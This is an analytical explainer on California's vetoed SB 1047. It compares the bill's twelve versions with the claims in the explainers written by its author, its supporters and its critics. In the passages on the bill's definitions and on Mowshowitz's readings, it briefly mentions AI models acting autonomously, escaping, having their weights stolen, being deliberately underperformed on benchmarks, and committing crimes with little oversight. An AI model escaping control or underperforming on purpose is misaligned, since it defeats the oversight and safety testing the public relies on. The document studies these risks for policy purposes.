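# Explainers, FAQs and annotated readings of California's SB 1047

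## The bill, its changing text and the people who explained it

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill never became law, so no court ruled on what its clauses meant.

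While the bill was before the legislature, Wiener, his allies, trade associations, law firms, AI researchers and legislative staff all published documents explaining what it said or would do. These documents are all explainers, whether they were FAQs, guides, rebuttal letters or press advisories. An annotated reading is an explainer that quotes the bill and comments on it clause by clause. The explainers contradicted one another on basic points, such as which companies the bill covered and whether an executive could go to jail. Some of these contradictions reflected real disagreement, but many arose because the text changed ten times before the final vote.

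### What the bill required, and of whom

Nearly everything in the bill depended on the definition of "covered model". CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the nonprofit newsroom's legislative database, includes the final version of the bill and the earlier ones. The final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Committee staff in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, estimated in June 2024 that the FLOP threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model then in existence.

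A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning one, which means training an existing model further on new data. The line for that was 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three tenths of the main threshold, at a cost above $10 million. A copy or lightly modified version that stayed under the fine-tuning threshold was a derivative model, and the original developer remained responsible for it. This mattered most to people who release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, since they have no hold over a copy once it is on someone else's machine. (Most of the explainers call such models "open source".)

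Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of any derivatives under the developer's control. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and then take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

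"Critical harm" was a short list of disasters:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

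Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, roughly what a sensible person in the same position would do. Before August the bill instead used "reasonable assurance", which from June onwards was defined as not meaning full or practical certainty. Several of the fiercest arguments between explainers were about these two phrases.

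Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not punish employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only where the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

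The bill placed a smaller set of duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. They had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. The bill covered clusters that could reach 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days. It also planned a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though CalCompute would go ahead only if a future budget paid for it.

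### Author, sponsors and the road to the governor's desk

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that formally back it are its sponsors. Elsewhere in the United States, "sponsor" usually means the legislator, and the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists Wiener as SB 1047's sponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, led the organised opposition in the first half of the year.

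A California bill starts in its author's house. Policy committees hear it first, then an appropriations committee reviews it if it would cost the state money, and then the whole house votes. The other house repeats these steps. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes. Clerks then prepare the final, "enrolled" text, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature did not override the veto of SB 1047.

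Before each hearing, the committee's staff write a report on the bill, called a committee analysis. Much of the rewriting also happens at the hearing. Staff negotiate changes with the bill's author, he accepts them, and a new official print appears, sometimes within a day.

SB 1047 went before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April. The Senate Appropriations Committee scheduled it for 16 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a page of a bill-tracking service. The full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In the Assembly, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took it up on 18 June and the Judiciary Committee passed it on 2 July. The full Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. By the second Senate vote, the bill had become famous. It had also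 become weaker in several respects, yet its margin in the Senate fell.

### Twelve versions in seven months

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill: the introduced text, ten amended versions and the enrolled text. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which is the 16 April version, gives the same dates for the first four versions in its heading. The committee analyses confirm the dates of the 20 March and 5 June versions. The following sequence matches LegiScan's dates to the series of texts at CalMatters.

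| Date in 2024 | Version | Changes that matter for explainers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | Covers models above 10^26 FLOP and models of similar performance. Creates the Frontier Model Division, a state office to oversee the bill. Requires developers to decide before training whether they can rule out dangerous capabilities. |
| 20 March | Amended | Keeps both tests for a covered model. Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysed this version. |
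| 8 April | Amended | Drops a leftover "in 2024" from the computing threshold. |
| 16 April | Amended | Makes the safety decision before training optional and renames it a "limited duty exemption". |
| 30 April and 16 May | Amended twice | Trims the Frontier Model Division's tasks. The similar-performance test stays. |
| 5 June | Amended | Adds the $100 million threshold and removes the similar-performance test. Limits full shutdown to copies held by the developer or by a computing cluster. Defines "reasonable assurance". |
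| 20 June | Amended | Removes the limited duty exemption. Rewrites full shutdown around training, the covered model and the derivatives a developer controls. Sets the fine-tuning line at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. |
| 3 July | Amended | Rewrites the definition of critical harm. Requires yearly outside audits from 2028. |
| 19 August | Amended | Removes certification under penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. Replaces reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Limits full shutdown to models the developer controls. Adds the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and brings audits forward to 2026. |
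| 22 August | Amended | Leaves the definitions of covered model, critical harm and full shutdown as they were. |
| 3 September | Enrolled | Final text for the governor. |

The change of 5 June did the most to put explainers out of date. Until then, a model could fall under the bill without reaching 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's April wording also covered a model trained with so much computing that "it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained above the threshold in 2024. Because training methods improve, a given level of performance takes less computing every year, so a standard fixed at 2024 would have covered smaller and cheaper models over time.

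The $100 million threshold works in the opposite direction. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million in 2024 might cost less a few years later and no longer be covered by the bill. Assembly staff warned in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that if such models became both cheap and dangerous, the legislature might have to change the figure. A reader in July who knew only the April version would have been wrong about whether the bill's reach would grow or shrink over time.

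The definition of shutdown changed in smaller steps. In April it covered every copy of a covered model, including derivatives, on any computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", whoever that person was. The June amendments limited it to particular companies, and the August amendments applied the words "controlled by a developer" to the covered model itself as well as its derivatives. The spring and early summer texts required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. After 19 August the bill required only an ordinary signed statement from the officer. Amendments that day also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave most of its work to the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

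The official prints show deleted words struck through and new words in italics. Copies that lose the formatting run the two together, so even a careful reader could misread them. In one such copy of the 16 April print, the summary at the top says the bill would "require authorize a developer" to make the safety decision before training. "Authorize" was replacing "require", which made the decision optional rather than mandatory.

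Committee analyses can also describe text that has not yet been published. The Assembly privacy committee's report of 18 June describes the bill "as proposed to be amended", meaning the version printed two days later. Anyone who checked the report that evening against the official text, which was still the 5 June version, would have found a limited duty exemption that staff had just told legislators would be removed.

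### Who wrote explainers, and for whom

Legislators and their aides had the committee analyses, written before each vote by staff who work for the committee's chair. The Senate Judiciary report runs to 38 pages. Such reports mostly paraphrase the bill, but their wording can spread. Senate staff, summarising the full shutdown duty for the April hearing, called it a "kill switch", a phrase that critics later adopted. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also argued a position. They wrote that the bill had generated "commentary, consternation, and misconception" and tried to correct the misconceptions. Each official print also opens with a digest by the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyers, which is probably the only explainer that everyone who opened the bill had in front of them.

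Founders, executives and their lawyers wanted to know whether the bill applied to them and what it would cost. Law firms wrote notes for these readers, and such notes tend to stay close to the bill's text because clients may act on them. Orrick (2024), in a note of 19 July, quoted the definition of a covered model with its $100 million threshold and warned that the Assembly might amend the bill further, which it did a month later. Foley & Lardner (2024) described the bill after the 2 July committee vote and later added a notice of the veto at the top, a simple way to avoid misleading people who find the explainer late.

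Reporters worked to deadlines and relied more on press advisories, open letters, short FAQs and whichever sources answered their calls. Annotated readings were long and took patience to read, so their natural audience was researchers and the more technical founders. Unlike an FAQ, they let readers check the commentary against the clause beside it, though this advantage lasted only until the clause was amended or removed.

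### Four ways for a claim to go wrong

Calling a claim about SB 1047 "false" is often too crude, because people accused of spreading falsehoods had sometimes correctly read the bill's text from a month earlier. Claims in the explainers fall into four groups.

A claim was false when made if it contradicted the bill's text that day. It was outdated if it had been right about an earlier version and someone repeated it after the text changed. Other claims were predictions about enforcement, such as how an Attorney General would use a power, what a jury would call reasonable, or whether companies would stop releasing open-weight models out of caution. The wording can make such a prediction more or less plausible, but nobody can settle it because the bill was vetoed. The last group is disagreements of values, where both sides read a clause the same way but differ over whether it is a good idea.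 The Assembly staff were mostly making a value judgment when they assured legislators that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", although the sentence appeared among others that anyone could check against the text.

Judging a claim about the bill therefore requires knowing the claim's date, the bill's text on that date, and the relevant clause. From February until 5 June, for example, the text supported the claim that the bill covered small models that matched large ones, at least if "small" meant needing less computing, although no existing model was yet powerful enough to qualify. The text stopped supporting that claim on 5 June, so anyone who made it in July was repeating outdated information.

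Supporters' explanations could also become outdated. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an undated explainer on the supporters' campaign website, describes the bill as applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "and other models with similar capabilities". That last phrase was a fair summary of the bill before 5 June. On any later day, the campaign was telling startups that the bill reached further than it did, which was the fear its allies were trying to calm.

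## The author's and sponsors' explainers

The phrase "similar capabilities" on the campaign website made the bill look bigger than it was, but most of the errors in the supporters' official material made it look smaller than its text allowed. Wiener and the sponsors wanted founders, researchers and legislators to see a small bill aimed at a few rich companies, and that picture was largely right.

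### The case for a narrow bill

Supporters started from the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers had made to the White House. Many of these developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Wiener built on this in two letters, *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024) and *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (1 July 2024). He argued that voluntary commitments can lapse when a company changes its leaders or a competitor gets ahead, so the state should make them mandatory, and that companies already keeping their commitments would have little extra to do.

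The bill would also cover only disasters. Wiener accepted that no existing model could cause them, but thought that later ones might. He wanted the law to count only "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine. Help with designing a new biological weapon and using it without getting caught would count, but instructions for making a bomb would not, because anyone can look them up.

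The bill would not require a licence to train or release a model. Developers would assess their own models, and only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. In May, Wiener listed three tougher ideas he had rejected: a licence before release, automatic liability for damage, and a right for any member of the public to sue. Startups could continue as before, since almost none could afford to train a model large enough for the bill to cover.

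*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio et al., 2024) made the same case to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 7 August. The signatories, three prominent AI researchers and a Harvard law professor, called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. They rejected the claim that companies would leave California, arguing that no large developer would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests.

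Most of this is correct. No version of the bill set up a licensing scheme, and the point about existing commitments is fair when it comes to testing. But promising to test a model doesn't commit a company to building a shutdown capability, giving the state a copy of the safety protocol or signing a yearly certificate of compliance. The professors were careful to write only that companies had committed to "many" of the bill's measures.

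The "no licence" claim also left out a requirement added in June. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attached new text to their report, and it became the 20 June version of the bill. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before releasing a covered model, and the Frontier Model Division would decide which auditors qualified. Eleven days after the 20 June version, Wiener wrote that developers needed no permission or licence "from the government". That was literally true, but a founder who read it would not have guessed that anyone outside the company had to sign off.

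### The campaign FAQ

The website's FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, is the plainest of these documents. It opens with brief highlights: the bill covers models above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, addresses three kinds of disaster, and does not apply to the vast majority of startups. Longer answers to common questions follow, then links to the bill's full text and a "walk through" of it.

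The highlights and the answers describe different versions of the bill. The cost threshold at the top cannot be older than 5 June, while many of the answers date from the spring. The page and Wiener's May letter contain almost the same sentence about "an extremely small set of AI developers", so they probably share a draft. Someone then updated the top of the page and left much of the rest unchanged. The page still mixed versions in January 2026, more than a year after the veto.

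| The FAQ's description | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose their precautions to the Department of Technology | The 20 June version moved the Frontier Model Division out of that department. From August the reports went to the Attorney General. |
| Cloud companies and developers of covered models must publish transparent prices | The rule was still in the bill in June. The enrolled text has no such rule. |
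| A new advisory council speaks up for open-source AI | The June versions had an advisory committee. The enrolled text has only a seat for the open-source community on the Board of Frontier Models. |
| Developers take precautions for models "self-assessed to be risky" | Since 20 June the duties before training applied to every covered model. |

The last row matters most because its mistake favoured the bill. Until 20 June, a developer who could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability could claim the limited duty exemption and skip most of the bill's requirements. "Self-assessed to be risky" fairly described the models still subject to them. At the 18 June hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, Wiener accepted committee amendments that included removing the exemption. After that change, the duties applied however harmless a developer expected its model to be. The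 FAQ still presented the exemption as available, although the bill's own side had agreed to remove it.

Some omissions also made the bill look simpler than it was. The FAQ lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes committed by AI systems, but not the bill's fourth category, other grave harms of comparable severity, which was open-ended in a way that worries lawyers. The FAQ also doesn't mention outside auditors. It credits the bill with "creating CalCompute" but leaves out the condition that a future budget had to pay for it.

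But the FAQ explains enforcement better than Wiener's July letter does. It describes civil suits against developers who cause catastrophic harm or "threaten public safety", so a reader would at least know that the state might act before a disaster.

### The open letter of 20 May

Wiener published *An Open Letter to the AI Community* the day before the Senate vote, after several weeks of angry social media posts about the bill. It makes the fullest case for the bill of any official explainer and also concedes the most. His main message to readers was that he was eager to work with them to improve the bill. He accepted that some critics worried in good faith that the "current language" might burden smaller developers and academics. He said he was considering changing the definitions of covered model and derivative model.

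Both definitions changed sixteen days after the letter, in the California Legislature's 5 June text. That version added the $100 million threshold. It also stopped treating a heavily fine-tuned model as a derivative of the original, which took some responsibility off the original developer.

The letter also accurately described the size of the models covered by the bill as it stood on 20 May. Wiener gave the thresholds as 10^26 FLOP "or those with similar capabilities" and presented $100 million as what such a model cost "today".

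Wiener's claim in May that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models" was harder to defend. The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), directed developers to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model to cause a critical harm. The 5 June text kept this duty and had a matching one for release. Assembly committee staff thought the release clause appeared to ban the deployment of dangerous models. They added that "refrain" arguably only asked developers to try their best, and they replaced it with a flat prohibition. That ambiguity gave Wiener some basis for his claim, but the better reading was that the bill did ban training or deploying some models. In July he made the safer claim that the bill did not "ban models above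 a certain size".

He also called the civil penalties "extremely modest except in the case of repeated, flagrant, malicious behavior". The May text allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. The later violation did not have to be flagrant or malicious, so a developer that made two honest mistakes could face the higher maximum, though a court could set the penalty lower.

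Elsewhere Wiener described what he meant the bill to do rather than what it required. For example, he wrote that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's hands, but the printed definition still covered copies held by any "person". He may well have been sincere about his intention, and the June amendments moved the text towards it. But critics were reading the printed text, and his letter was unlikely to settle the matter, because he assured them the problem did not exist while also promising to fix the bill's wording.

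The passage on existing law was more useful. Wiener explained that anyone hurt by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Some commentators seemed to think that AI developers could not yet be sued and that SB 1047 would change this. The bill left existing liability in place and added its own duties. Wiener also said it would make developers' duties clearer, which is a prediction about how courts would use the bill.

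### The reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz

Wiener's tone had become harsher by the start of July. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, had sent an opposition letter, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had campaigned against the bill in podcasts, posts and a website. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* answers their claims one at a time, usually by quoting or summarising the claim, calling it false or inaccurate, and then explaining what the bill does.

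The method works well when the claim is about the text and Wiener puts the text beside it. Y Combinator had warned that courts might apply the bill to "pedestrian software" such as Google's search algorithm. In reply he quoted the bill's definition of an AI model in full, from the version then in force, and pointed to the computing and cost thresholds. However broadly a judge read the definition, ordinary software would not come near them. (He spoiled the answer slightly by writing that "frontier model" is not a term used in SB 1047, although the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division. No duty depended on the term, which is presumably what he meant.)

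Wiener was also right about companies outside California. Y Combinator had written that they "will be free from this burden as written", and he replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. The bill's definition of "developer" has no geographical limit, not even a requirement to do business in California, which further weakens Y Combinator's reading. The law firm Morgan Lewis also wrote in its August note, *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), that developers based elsewhere would have to comply if they offered their services in California.

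But Wiener put that answer under a heading that called it false that the bill would undermine innovation and drive companies away. He was telling founders who feared for their industry that they had a fact wrong, when they were making a forecast. He had evidence that made the forecast look unlikely, such as the failed predictions that San Francisco would lose its technology industry to Miami and Austin, but that evidence couldn't prove it false in the way that the bill's text can prove a reading of a clause false.

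Elsewhere, Wiener rebutted claims slightly different from the ones his opponents had made. He reported that both firms "stress that SB 1047 creates potential liability for model developers". The bill did create such liability, as he acknowledged a few lines later by discussing "the liability created by SB 1047", but his heading presented the firms' point as a "false claim" about new liability for startups. He also called a16z's statement that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" misleading, on the grounds that it suggested the bill covered startups. The quoted words do not mention startups, and the bill at the time did contain a criminal penalty, for perjury. Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse was much less defensible, and Wiener had good reason to single it out.

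Wiener's claim that startups "aren't covered by the bill" was too strong. The bill had no exemption for young or small companies, and a well-funded startup could cross its thresholds. In the same letter, Wiener acknowledged that heavy fine-tuning could also bring a company under the bill. Bengio and colleagues got this right in August, when they wrote that the costs were out of reach "for all but the largest startups".

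Wiener was milder towards the end of the letter. He wrote "I can understand this concern" about the complaint that the 10^26 FLOP threshold was arbitrary, and explained that it left out models which testers had already checked for dangerous capabilities. He responded to the complaint that the bill was vague by asking the firms to send better wording. These passages read more like the May letter and probably had a better chance of persuading undecided readers.

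He quoted very little of the bill apart from its definition of an AI model, and he did not give section numbers or the date of the version he was describing. Although readers could see the opponents' words he was answering, they could not easily check his answer against the bill. This matters most for his description of when the state could sue.

### Could the state sue before a catastrophe?

Wiener wrote in July that the bill let the Attorney General sue "if and only if" a developer of a covered model had failed to evaluate it or to mitigate catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The current version of the bill at the time was dated 20 June. His statement is plainly inconsistent with the previous version, dated 5 June.

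Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, the Attorney General could sue anyone who was violating the chapter. The court could order the developer to stop doing something, or to delete the model, but only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or in response to an imminent threat to public safety. None of these had to be catastrophic. The civil penalty of up to 10 or 30 percent required no such harm or threat, so from 2026 a developer that never wrote a safety protocol could have faced a penalty even if nobody had been hurt.

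The June rewrite seems to have left this alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's report on the coming version still tied court orders to harm or an imminent threat, and listed the penalties separately without that limit. Staff also noted that Wiener had agreed to restructure the enforcement scheme later, with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. He was therefore badly wrong on the day he wrote. Six weeks earlier, he had written in the May letter that the Attorney General could stop a release by proving an imminent threat, which was much closer to the text.

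The limit on penalties came later. Morgan Lewis listed it in August among the changes from earlier versions, alongside the removal of criminal penalties. The July sentence was still untrue after that change. The California Legislature's enrolled text allows the large penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat, but it puts no such condition on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. In June the state needed harm or an imminent threat to seek an injunction but not a penalty, and by September this was reversed, so the Attorney General could go to court before a catastrophe under both versions.

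The error undercut Wiener's argument that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than ordinary tort law. It was narrower in some ways, since the bill covered few companies and let only one official sue. But a tort claim for damages normally requires that someone has suffered harm, and the June bill's penalties did not. The risk of fines for paperwork was real, but Wiener told founders in the letter that it did not exist.

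### Explainers written for the August text

Two documents from late in the debate were more exact. One is the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned and undated guide that matches the August amendments and is probably the "walk through" linked from the campaign FAQ. It follows the bill's section numbers, includes the fourth category of critical harm, and distinguishes injunctions from penalties. It also explains that the bill no longer included an earlier criminal penalty for lying, which helped readers who had heard about jail.

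It has mistakes too. It gives $50,000 as the fine for a developer that breaks the whistleblower rules, whereas the enrolled text refers to a separate penalty in the state's Labor Code. Still, a reader could find and check the relevant section, and someone who read the summary after the FAQ would have noticed that the Department of Technology no longer received anything.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI models, did not sponsor the bill. Its press advisory, *SB 1047: What You Need to Know* (2024), is a few pages of questions and answers. Under further reading, it lists the bill as "updated 8/19/2024", so a reporter could tell which version the advisory described. None of the campaign's own explainers did this. The advisory also marks changes to the bill with words such as "no longer".

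The advisory's answer on penalties avoids the July mistake. It says that developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat, but that a court could still issue an injunction before a critical harm occurred, for example to make a developer fix a glaring vulnerability. The claim about civil penalties is slightly too broad, because the whistleblower penalties did not depend on harm. The advisory also describes the Board of Frontier Models as having only an advisory role, although the enrolled text required the board to approve regulations before they took effect. Like the FAQ, it leaves out the fourth category of harm. These are small faults in a short document, which mostly hedges where it should. For instance, it says the shutdown rule exempts "most" open-source models.

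The advisory's reading list has two more entries after the bill: a guide by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was not part of the campaign, and the campaign's FAQ. The FAQ probably still described parts of the bill as it stood in spring, so a reporter who had just read an accurate account of the August text could click through to a partly outdated one.

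## Independent supporters' guides and close readings

The Future of Life Institute recommended Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to reporters. It was the fourth explainer on SB 1047 by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. He wanted the bill to pass, but he did not work for the campaign and could point out faults that Wiener had good reason not to mention. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, also supported the bill and published close readings of it in May 2024.

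### Three readings before the Guide

In February, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the introduced text section by section in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). He seemed to want a tougher bill. He worried that the penalties were too weak, and that a shutdown duty limited to the developer's own copies would fail in a real emergency. He also worried that a developer might make its model do badly on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) on purpose, since a model that scored below an already exempt one could count as safe. He liked the clause that brought in smaller models of similar performance. He was not troubled by derivative models, since anyone building on an existing model was "fine by default". He also answered the policy researcher Dean Ball, who soon replied with *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*.

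By the end of April many more people were angry about the bill, partly because of a doubtful claim that the legislature had fast-tracked it. Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for objections, read the bill again and on 2 May published *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), which answers about thirty questions.

The best answers are to critics who had done their own analysis. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, started from an FBI figure of about $12.5 billion for a year's losses to internet crime. He argued that if 5 percent of criminals used whichever open model was best, that model would play a part in roughly $625 million of damage, exceeding the bill's $500 million threshold even if it had made none of the crimes worse. Mowshowitz replied that, under the bill's text, ordinary online fraud fell outside the specific categories of cyberattack and autonomous crime. He added that the open-ended category of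 other threats "of comparable severity" could not mean $500 million of any damage, because the narrower categories would then have had no purpose. This is a reasonable legal argument, though a court would not have been bound to accept it. He proposed extra wording anyway because so many people were reading the clause as Pope did.

The critics also changed Mowshowitz's mind about derivative models. As Pope and others pointed out, the bill set no limit on how much training someone could add to a model before it stopped being a derivative. In Mowshowitz's example, a company, Acme, takes Meta's Llama 3 and trains it with a further 10^27 FLOP, ten times the bill's main threshold. Meta would remain responsible for a far more capable model it had not built, and Acme would have no duties. He suggested that a model should stop being a derivative once the extra training passed 25 percent of the computing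 used to train the original or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower.

Mowshowitz's other main complaint was about the test for a hazardous capability, which in the spring text was whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without access to any covered model. Once offices everywhere used covered models for payroll and email, almost any crime might be harder to commit without one. He wanted the comparison to be with covered models already known to be safe.

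The June change to derivative models partly met his first request, and the August text adjusted the $500 million figure for inflation, as he had also asked. The legislature did not adopt his comparison with safe covered models. It is unclear how much he influenced these changes, since several critics had raised the derivative problem.

Mowshowitz cut the Q&A to about 3,000 words for an *Asterisk* magazine article, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024). He kept both complaints and both proposed fixes, which is more than most campaign material would have included. But the cutting introduced mistakes. The article says that a model below the computing threshold is not covered if it "doesn't outperform" the models above it, but the bill also covered models that matched them. The article also answers "No" to the question of whether the bill creates a new regulatory agency,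 then describes the new Frontier Model Division in the next sentence. Mowshowitz's point was that the division could not bring cases, order arrests or block a release, which would have been a good answer to critics who had talked about police powers even without the "No".

### The layers of the Guide

Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* appeared on 20 August, a day after the largest set of amendments. It is about 15,000 words long, and he arranged it so that most readers could stop early.

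The Guide begins with "the One Thing To Know", which is that the law does not apply to anyone who stays below the dollar thresholds for training and fine-tuning and does not rent out a very large computing cluster. He notes one small exception, for some whistleblower rules. Only a new law could change this, a point he stressed after hearing of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident of it. Three summaries follow: a short one, one of nine lines, and a list of what those two leave out. In the long version that comes next, he quotes the more important clauses, paraphrases others in square brackets and comments on them. The Guide ends with objections and reasons to oppose the bill.

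The layers work well when a summary's simplifications make the bill seem broader than it was. The opening mentions only the dollar thresholds, and the list of omissions adds that a model also had to pass 10^26 FLOP. That condition could only exclude models from the bill, so a founder who read only the opening might have worried unnecessarily but would not have missed a duty.

The nine-line summary is less careful about fines. In it, Mowshowitz wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation "causes or materially enables critical harms", and that otherwise a court could only issue orders. The clause he quotes much further down set a much lower threshold, which a single injury or an imminent threat to public safety would have met. The mistake made the bill look milder than it was, as Wiener's July letter had done. Mowshowitz's longer commentary mentions the imminent threat,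 but the summary was the part of the Guide that people were most likely to read and repeat.

Mowshowitz's copy of the bill also kept some struck-out words, though he asked readers to report any he had failed to delete. One rule he quotes appears to tell developers to send changes in their safety protocol to both the Attorney General and the Frontier Model Division, and gives two deadlines. The division and the shorter deadline had been struck out. His commentary gives the right deadline, so an attentive reader could have worked out what had happened.

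### From statute to plain English

Mowshowitz, for example, quotes the bill's definition of a "safety incident", which developers had to report, and then restates it in plainer words. The definition covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways.

| The August text | Mowshowitz's translation |
|---|---|
| The model acts on its own, other than at a user's request | The model did things it "wasn't supposed to be able to do" |
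| Theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's parameters, or unauthorised access to them | The model was stolen or escaped |
| A critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including limits on modifying the model | (no equivalent) |
| Unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm | Someone used the model to cause or materially enable critical harm |

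He also added the condition that an incident counts only if the developer was at fault for failing to take reasonable care, but the quoted definition does not mention fault. He may have been thinking of the definition of critical harm, which excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. That is a test of causation, and a developer who took reasonable care could still have caused or materially enabled a harm.

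The difference could have mattered a great deal if, for example, foreign spies had stolen a dangerous model from a company with excellent security. The bill's text would have required the company to tell the state within three days, but under the translation it would have had nothing to report. Mowshowitz had read an earlier version of the definition more closely in February, when he noticed that unsafe behaviour did not count if a user had asked for it. Still, readers could quickly check his August translation against the clause directly above it, while readers of the campaign's FAQ had to find the bill themselves.

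Mowshowitz quotes the duties before training in full, restates them as a long list in plain English, and then shortens the list twice. The last version has only two instructions, which are to set out reasonable safety procedures in advance and then follow them. He admits that this version is "lossy", but the simplification is a real help to anyone lost in a page of subclauses.

Important material is missing before that admission, though. In the first list, developers must test whether derivative models could be dangerous and explain how they have allowed for changes that other people might make after training. The next list omits this, which was probably the hardest duty for a company that planned to release a model's weights, since anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded.

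### Thirty objections and three good reasons

Mowshowitz then answers thirty objections under labelled headings. He calls nine of them false claims, three wholly or partly moot, and fifteen simply "objections". He does not accept the other three as objections to the bill.

"Moot" was a useful label for objections to a bill that kept changing. He used it to set aside the argument that the Frontier Model Division would overregulate, without accusing anyone of inventing the division. He called the claim that nobody could give reasonable assurance "moot and false" because the phrase "reasonable assurance" was no longer in the bill and, in his view, had never meant proof of safety.

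He used the word "false" too freely. One of the nine claims he labels false is that many startups would leave California, which is a prediction, and he treats it as one by offering to bet against it. Another is that several fine-tuners could conspire to stay below the threshold. He calls this "a reasonable worry" but answers that courts would see through the trick. They might have, but he also notes in his list of the August changes that a single developer had to do all the fine-tuning for the threshold to apply, so the worry had some basis in the text.

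His labels also don't show that he changed his mind. In August he wrote that critics had "rightfully lambasted" a very early version of the bill for relying on checks of capabilities, apparently meaning the similar-performance test, which he had liked in February and defended in May.

Mowshowitz's most ambitious answer is to the objection that existing law already punished what the bill would forbid. He mostly agreed, but argued that if a careless developer could already be sued into bankruptcy, the bill could hardly destroy any business that wasn't breaking the law. He said the bill's main addition was transparency, because companies would have to publish their safety plans and test results. The podcast host Nathan Labenz, who had once nearly withdrawn his tentative support, repeated this description in Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*.

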